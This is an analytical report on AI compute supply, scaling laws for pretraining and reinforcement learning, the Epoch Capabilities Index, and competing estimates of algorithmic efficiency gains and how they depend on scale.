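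The memory shortage will take years to ease. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027, and most new factories will not open until 2027 or 2028 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). By August 2026, manufacturers had already negotiated much of their 2027 output (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

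But compute can grow rapidly during a shortage, because a shortage means only that demand at current prices exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. These chips were more powerful, so the compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

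Optimists can also point out that TSMC eased the packaging shortage and that money is now available to do the same for memory. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines those lines need. But a memory factory takes years to build, and its owner has to guess what demand will be when it opens. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity, a risk that gives manufacturers a reason to expand cautiously.

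Logic dies may be the next bottleneck, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process. But AI companies have more room to expand here, because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and they can outbid phone and PC makers for more.

### Electricity and construction

According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has grown 2.3 times a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Pilz and colleagues found a slower trend, doubling every year, in their data up to early 2025. They calculated that if the slower trend continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to a summary republished by Human Progress. That is nearly five times as much power as all of OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025.

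Cheaper solar power and batteries, Suleyman's answer to the energy problem, may matter less than he implies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so a developer could pay far more than the usual price for electricity without changing the total cost much. A large site also needs permits and a grid connection, and spending more can't easily shorten the wait for them. Anthropic has dealt with the delay by spreading 1.43 gigawatts over five sites whose developers had already secured power. Past growth gives little indication of how many more such sites the grid can supply.

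Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. The delay doesn't by itself lower the growth rate, because companies can start more sites earlier. But it makes expansion riskier, because a company that wants to keep quadrupling its compute every year has to plan today for about 18 times (4^2.1) its present capacity. If demand falls short, it will be paying for buildings it doesn't need.

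Outside suppliers of computing capacity also miss deadlines. Because of such delays, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the $50 billion it had planned, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

Known construction plans suggest that growth in the largest sites will slow. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 holds it now, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the same pace, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest site by then, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million. That implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months. Growth could be faster if companies add chips to existing sites or are building others that Epoch AI hasn't found, since its database covers only an estimated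 44% of global AI compute. Developers can also train one model across several sites, so the compute used for training could grow faster than the largest site.

### The nine-month limit

Training runs can't keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, even if chips, money and power stay plentiful. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so beyond a certain run length, a developer with a set release date gets a better model by starting later and training for less time.

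Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A training run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date must start *L* years earlier, with technology worse by a factor of e^(−*gL*). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips by 1.35 times, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.40. The best length, and therefore the limit, is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, and faster progress in algorithms would shorten it.

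On current trends, the longest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

Developers could compensate by using more chips, either in larger clusters or across several sites, and they can add chips partway through a run. This would preserve the fivefold trend for some time, since the largest runs still use only a small share of the leading companies' compute. But that share would grow faster, so training runs would sooner depend on total chip production.

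### What a slowdown would look like

Slower growth in spending would not stop compute from growing, because new chips add to those already running. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute after several years in which both sales and the stock grew 2.5 times a year. About 60 of those units arrived in the last year. If buyers then spend the same amount every year, they add at least another 60 units each time, and more as chips improve:

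| Years later | Sales keep growing 2.5× a year | Flat spending, chips improve 49% a year | Flat spending, no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 189 | 160 |
| 2 | 625 | 323 | 220 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 521 | 280 |

If spending stays flat and chips keep improving, the stock of compute still grows more than fivefold in three years. The figures don't account for owners retiring old chips, but AI hardware generally lasts several years, and the oldest chips make up little of the total because later purchases were so much larger.

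Flat spending would still be a large change for the leading developers. It would give them five times more compute in three years, while the compute used in training runs has been growing that much every year. Developers could keep improving their algorithms on the chips they had, so the tasks that agents can finish would probably keep getting longer, though more slowly.

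## What more training compute buys

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth would depend on how much each extra unit of compute improves a model. Researchers have measured this most precisely for pretraining, where they can track how well a model predicts text.

### Scaling laws for pretraining

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error, usually called loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because people can continue most sentences in many ways.

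In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss follows a power law, falling by a fixed percentage each time developers multiply the compute by a given factor. They found the same pattern for model size and data, and it held over several orders of magnitude. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Kaplan's team recommended increasing model size faster than data as compute grows.

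Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with Kaplan's team in 2022. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They then followed this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens of data per parameter. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters Kaplan's team had counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews that work and confirms Hoffmann's guidance.

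Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*E* is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. These two terms make up the reducible error, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly each shrinks.

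The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper by reading each point's position and colour, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early, because they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The corrected formula agrees with the 20-token rule:

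*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

### Ten times more compute

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens make a convenient starting point. Training compute is about 6*ND*, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. To use ten times as much while keeping model and data in balance, a developer multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The corrected formula then gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Total error |
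|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by about a third. The original constants give a cut of 30%, so the correction matters more for how developers divide their compute than for how much they gain from it. The lower rows are less certain because they describe models far larger than any Hoffmann's team used to fit the formula. The standard error on *E* is 0.03, about two-thirds of the reducible error in the last row.

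By the same formula, halving the reducible error takes about 49 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, each halving takes 2.4 years. If compute instead starts at 1 unit and grows by 4 units a year, the first halving takes 12 years and the second takes more than 580. Steady progress in pretraining therefore depends on exponential growth in compute, unless better methods make up the difference.

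### The dispute over diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord considers the gains small for the amount of compute they require. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he points to a graph on which halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took a million times more compute. He told 80,000 Hours that each further halving would take another millionfold increase.

Ord's figure is much larger than 49 because he counts the total loss, including the part that no amount of compute can remove. Under the corrected formula, developers could never halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.974, because 1.817 of it is irreducible. But the returns fall steeply by either measure. In the table, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, while the third lowers it by only 0.023 and requires a hundred times as much additional compute.

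Supporters of scaling accept these curves but draw a different conclusion. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, an improvement that takes a lot of compute but falls on the curve does not count as diminishing returns.

They also argue that small falls in loss have made models much more useful. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would raise the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token only from 13.9% to 14.6%. But that average covers many easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, and a few that depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as the answer to a sum, so a small change in it can hide a large improvement on the harder tokens. Ord calls scaling a huge success in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. The dispute is more about how long anyone can afford to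 keep scaling than about whether models have improved, and loss alone can't show whether the next improvement is worth its price.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the share of problems a model solves, which can't go above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how that share rises with compute. They found an S-shaped curve:

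*R* = *R*₀ + (*M* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*H*/*C*)^*s*)

*R* is the share solved after using compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *M* is the ceiling. *H* is the compute that delivers half the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. For Khatri's best recipe, ScaleRL, *s* was about 2. At that steepness, a model has made 9% of its possible gain after using about a third of *H*, and 91% after using about three times *H*. The tenfold increase in compute between those two points therefore brings about four-fifths of the gain, and all later increases together can add only the remaining 9%.

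Developers can raise the performance ceiling by changing the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, though they slowed early progress. A larger model raised it too, and surpassed a smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

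Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In a broader test, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, the pattern Meta reported for Muse Spark. Both fitted the early data almost equally well. When the team extended training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably. Early results can help a developer plan the next doubling of compute, but the developer can't tell from them where scores will stop rising.

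Cheng and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Most often, the trained model solved more problems than the original on its first attempt, but fewer when each model had 1,024 attempts per problem. Both measures improved, however, on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

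Reinforcement learning also works better on a well-pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more data improved faster. The team's fitted formula suggests that reinforcement learning's share of compute should rise with model size, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. A one-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same link between pretraining and later gains. Frontier models are far larger, so the exact shares may not carry over.

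How much more compute further gains will require is disputed. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord studied OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised it from 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from 20% to 80%.

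He also argued that scaling up reinforcement learning had seemed to require little extra compute only because it started small. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds 9% to the total. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods can make the curve much steeper. ScaleRL, for instance, improved more than twice as fast as an older method. These are good reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. But Ord's arithmetic about total cost still holds, so reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the rest of training for long.

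### From error to capability

To compare what models can do, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the index joins many of them together. The fitting procedure finds a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, that best match this formula:

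expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
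| ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

Because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, the procedure can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so researchers can check the results against both.

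Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made that check for compute in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. Capability rose by a roughly constant amount each time compute grew by the same factor. Converted to the current scale using the two anchor models, the average gain is about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three families.

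A gain of nine ECI points would take a model at ECI 140 from 25% to 68% on ARC-AGI, or from 39% to 57% on WeirdML. In the Chinchilla example, the same tenfold increase in compute lowered total loss by less than 3%. This supports the claim that small falls in loss can bring large gains, although each model family had only four models, all much smaller than today's largest.

### From 6 points a year to 14

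According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since o1-mini appeared in September 2024. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, only one point more than o1-mini had scored five months earlier.

Growth in training compute probably explains little of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase, a threefold increase would add about 4 points, but GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data, and from longer reasoning at run time.

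Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the speed-up to reasoning models, but developers made several changes within a few months: they used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Progress may therefore have sped up less in work that is hard to check.

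The faster trend has continued. In early September 2026, Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, projected a score of 165 to 166 for that month. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was about 16 points above the best model when Ord wrote his essay on reinforcement learning, so the limits he described have not yet slowed progress at the frontier. Scores still depend on the choice of benchmarks. Astra leads in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering.

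### Why the straight line settles little

On the ECI, the best models improve by the same number of points each year, but this doesn't show that AI progress is linear, because the shape of the curve depends on the unit. Under Epoch AI's formula, a gain of 14 points multiplies a model's odds of success (its expected score divided by the gap to a perfect score) by 19 on ARC-AGI and by 3 on WeirdML. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in odds and follows an S-curve when measured in percentages.

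Epoch AI's *FAQ* also converts index points to METR's time horizon, which roughly doubled with every 5 points when the index launched. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would make the tasks agents can finish seven times longer every year. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, another scale on which modelling assumptions determine the size of each step.

A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because smoothly changing the scale would stretch the trend equally just before and just after the break. But Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data about as well as two straight lines. *General capability* also suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may have sped up together because they share a measurement flaw. To tell whether progress is linear or exponential, forecasters therefore first have to choose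 a unit that matters outside the index, such as hours of human work.

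## Getting the same result from less compute

The best models have improved much faster than growth in their training compute can explain, because developers have learned to get more from each FLOP. Researchers measure this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result. If an old method needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 3 × 10²⁴, the gain is 3. A developer who spends the full 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵, because the old method would need that much to match the result.

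The last step assumes that the gain is 3 at every scale, and recent experiments cast doubt on that. The growth of this gain over time is usually called "algorithmic progress", but the term is loose because most measurements can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

### Two ways to measure progress

The simpler way to measure this is to choose a score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and calculate how fast the compute needed fell. Using this method in 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

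How quickly the required compute falls depends heavily on the target score. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. Those rates are equivalent to the required compute falling by factors of about 3 and 250,000 a year, respectively.

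Such absurd figures can arise when a trend is calculated from two models released close together. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), an essay for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year.

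The other way to measure this is to fit one formula for compute, date and performance to many models at once. This also includes models that set no records, so a single odd release affects the result less. But the result is unreliable if the formula is wrong.

### The historical baseline

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let both parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) go further each year:

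*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N* × e^(*gt*))^*a* + *B*/(*D* × e^(*ht*))^*b*

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so for a fixed amount of physical compute, effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h*.

They fitted variants of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. When they pooled the ten variants that predicted best, the central estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would be a gain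 of 256 times a year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods improved results as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because their data showed no gain as large as 10,000 times. They also suspected that some improvements help large models more than small ones.

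*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the formula assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. In reality some developers have better methods than others, and this affects how much compute and data they choose to use. If developers with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes part of the benefit to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, it overestimates progress. In simulations where true progress was 45% a year, a moderate correlation in one direction produced an estimate of 16.5%, and an equally strong correlation in the other direction produced 93%.

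Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress may be too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent *b* at about 0.37, while the historical data gave about 0.04. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by *b*, an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 12% a year.

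Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, accepts that the objection may be devastating. But a rate of 12% is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge despite using about the same training compute. According to Epoch AI, this implies a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency each year.

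### Catching up with an existing model

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster progress. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The author, Aaron Scher, applied the simpler method to models released between 2023 and 2025, measuring capability by average score on ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher drew a line through every model that had reached the level with less compute than any model before it. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year on an average weighted toward the levels with more data.

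The lines' yearly gains ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000. At the level with the steepest line, Grok 3 was the first model to qualify, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. The line was steep because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because anyone had made a tenfold improvement in a week. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suspected that the whole result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that used a lot of compute. Scher removed both and found that the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

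The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given score would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it writes many more tokens and costs more to run. Before the training that turned them into assistants, the two models were about equally capable. So some of the compute apparently saved in training was shifted to running the model.

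Shah raised the same point about reasoning, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, their estimates were close. Scher expected the compute needed to match one of 2025's best Chinese models to fall 20-fold within a year, and Shah expected about 13-fold. Both thought 3-fold a year was too low an estimate for catching up with an existing model.

These numbers shouldn't go into a forecast of what the best models will do next, because a developer that is catching up has help that the leader lacked. It knows that the goal is reachable, and it can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But Google had to train BERT first, and distilling it didn't extend what the best model could do.

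*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar gap across many developers. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. Improvements shared by the whole industry accounted for only a 7.5-fold gain, and the best models improved mainly because of a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute.

The speed of catching up matters most for how quickly an ability spreads. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls 16-fold a year, a developer could match the model two years from now with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7 × 10²⁵ if it falls 2.7-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold in laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, and that such laws might become unworkable once a dangerous model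 could be trained on a few ordinary chips.

### A best guess of ten times a year

In the February 2026 essay, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and estimated an efficiency gain of about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Over two years, that range compounds to between 4 and 2,500 times.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
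| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The 2025 estimate comes from the *Rosetta Stone* study, which subtracted the effect of extra compute and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. The range is wide because the study estimated the effect of compute from only the three Llama families.

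The same reasoning gives a rough check on the figure of 10. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scores 24 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that difference is equivalent to using about 460 times as much compute. If OpenAI actually used one to three times as much as it did for GPT-4, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 8 to 13 a year. That range probably overstates the improvement in training alone, because GPT-5 also uses more compute on each answer.

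But a gain of 10 times a year is hard to believe over a longer period. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are not very different. Ho offers two explanations. Much of the gain may have come from better data, and some improvements may become more valuable as models grow.

### Gains that grow with scale

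The best evidence for the second explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who have since revised their numbers. To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, they began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time to see how much compute it saved.

The test model was a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models, and lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it gave the largest single gain, of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67. A newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and most other changes gave less.

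These gains also don't multiply. Multiplying the separately measured gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a combined gain of 3.55 times, but when the team undid all four together, the gain was only 1.33 times. One possible reason is that engineers design the parts of a model to fit each other, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than it did in its original one.

The team then compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads tokens one by one and keeps a running summary. At this small scale, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute for the same result. Including published estimates for three improvements the team did not test, such as better data, raises the total gain to a factor of 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

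Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain by training both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's reducible error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A Transformer with the older parts improved almost as fast with added compute as the modern one, so the changes made since 2017 seem to help about equally at every size.

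They found a second gain of this kind in the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. The two approaches perform about equally well at moderate scales, but Kaplan's falls further behind as compute grows because it gives large models too little data. The researchers calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula without training any models.

Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the results give this reconstruction:

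| Change | Gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. Better data and untested inventions could fill the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000.

The total is very uncertain. At the team's 40 tokens per parameter, their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The reconstruction describes models trained with about 65,000 times more compute than any in the experiments, which ran for three days on eight chips. Over that distance, a small error in the slope of either line produces a large error in the total. When the team made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, keeping the lines fixed to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from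 485 to 35,860. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 6,930 for the same period, twice the current figure.

A smaller flaw is that the calculation for Hoffmann's recipe uses the constants Hoffmann's team first published, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed to be wrong. The corrected constants give a gain of about 2.4 instead of 3.7, and a total of roughly 2,100.

The main finding doesn't depend on the full extrapolation. The ablations directly measured how little most inventions save in small models, and the Transformer's advantage grew within the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test. A better objection is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might keep up better than the one tested.

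### Progress without new inventions

If a method's advantage grows with scale, the standard measurements can show algorithmic progress even when nobody has invented anything. Steven Byrnes explains how in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018, changed nothing else and kept adding compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, a study like the one from 2024 would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over the same period.

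The measured rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

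Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Hoffmann's recipe, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, who acknowledges never having trained a language model, tested the idea on nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Byrnes divides the roughly 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that runs faster on the chips and 8 for better data, though this split is guesswork. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below tenfold.

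The mixture-of-experts design's efficiency gain over ordinary Transformers may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which this gain grew with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, Gundlach's fixed factor of 2 is too low, and scale matters even more than the reconstruction implies.

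Recent progress fits this account less well. Gundlach's study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. According to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. The most capable models also improved quickly in 2025 without much more training compute, so an advantage that grows with compute can't be the main reason. Reasoning training may also work better on larger models, but nobody has measured how that benefit changes with scale as cleanly as Gundlach's team did for pretraining.

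### Why the two growth rates don't simply multiply

Forecasters usually treat compute and algorithms as independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies the growth in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate that effective compute rises about tenfold a year. If much of the efficiency gain comes from scale, that estimate holds only while compute keeps growing at its past rate.

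*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. In the usual one, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so tripling *A* always triples capability. The deliberately extreme alternative is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

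If efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would reduce the growth of effective compute more than a forecaster who treats efficiency as independent would expect. Suppose compute has been growing 5-fold a year and measured efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Compute growth then halves to 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency is independent and keeps growing 3-fold, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold a year, or about 420-fold in three years. If all the efficiency gain came from scale and follows compute along the same curve, efficiency growth falls to 1.9-fold a year, and effective compute grows only about 100-fold in three years.

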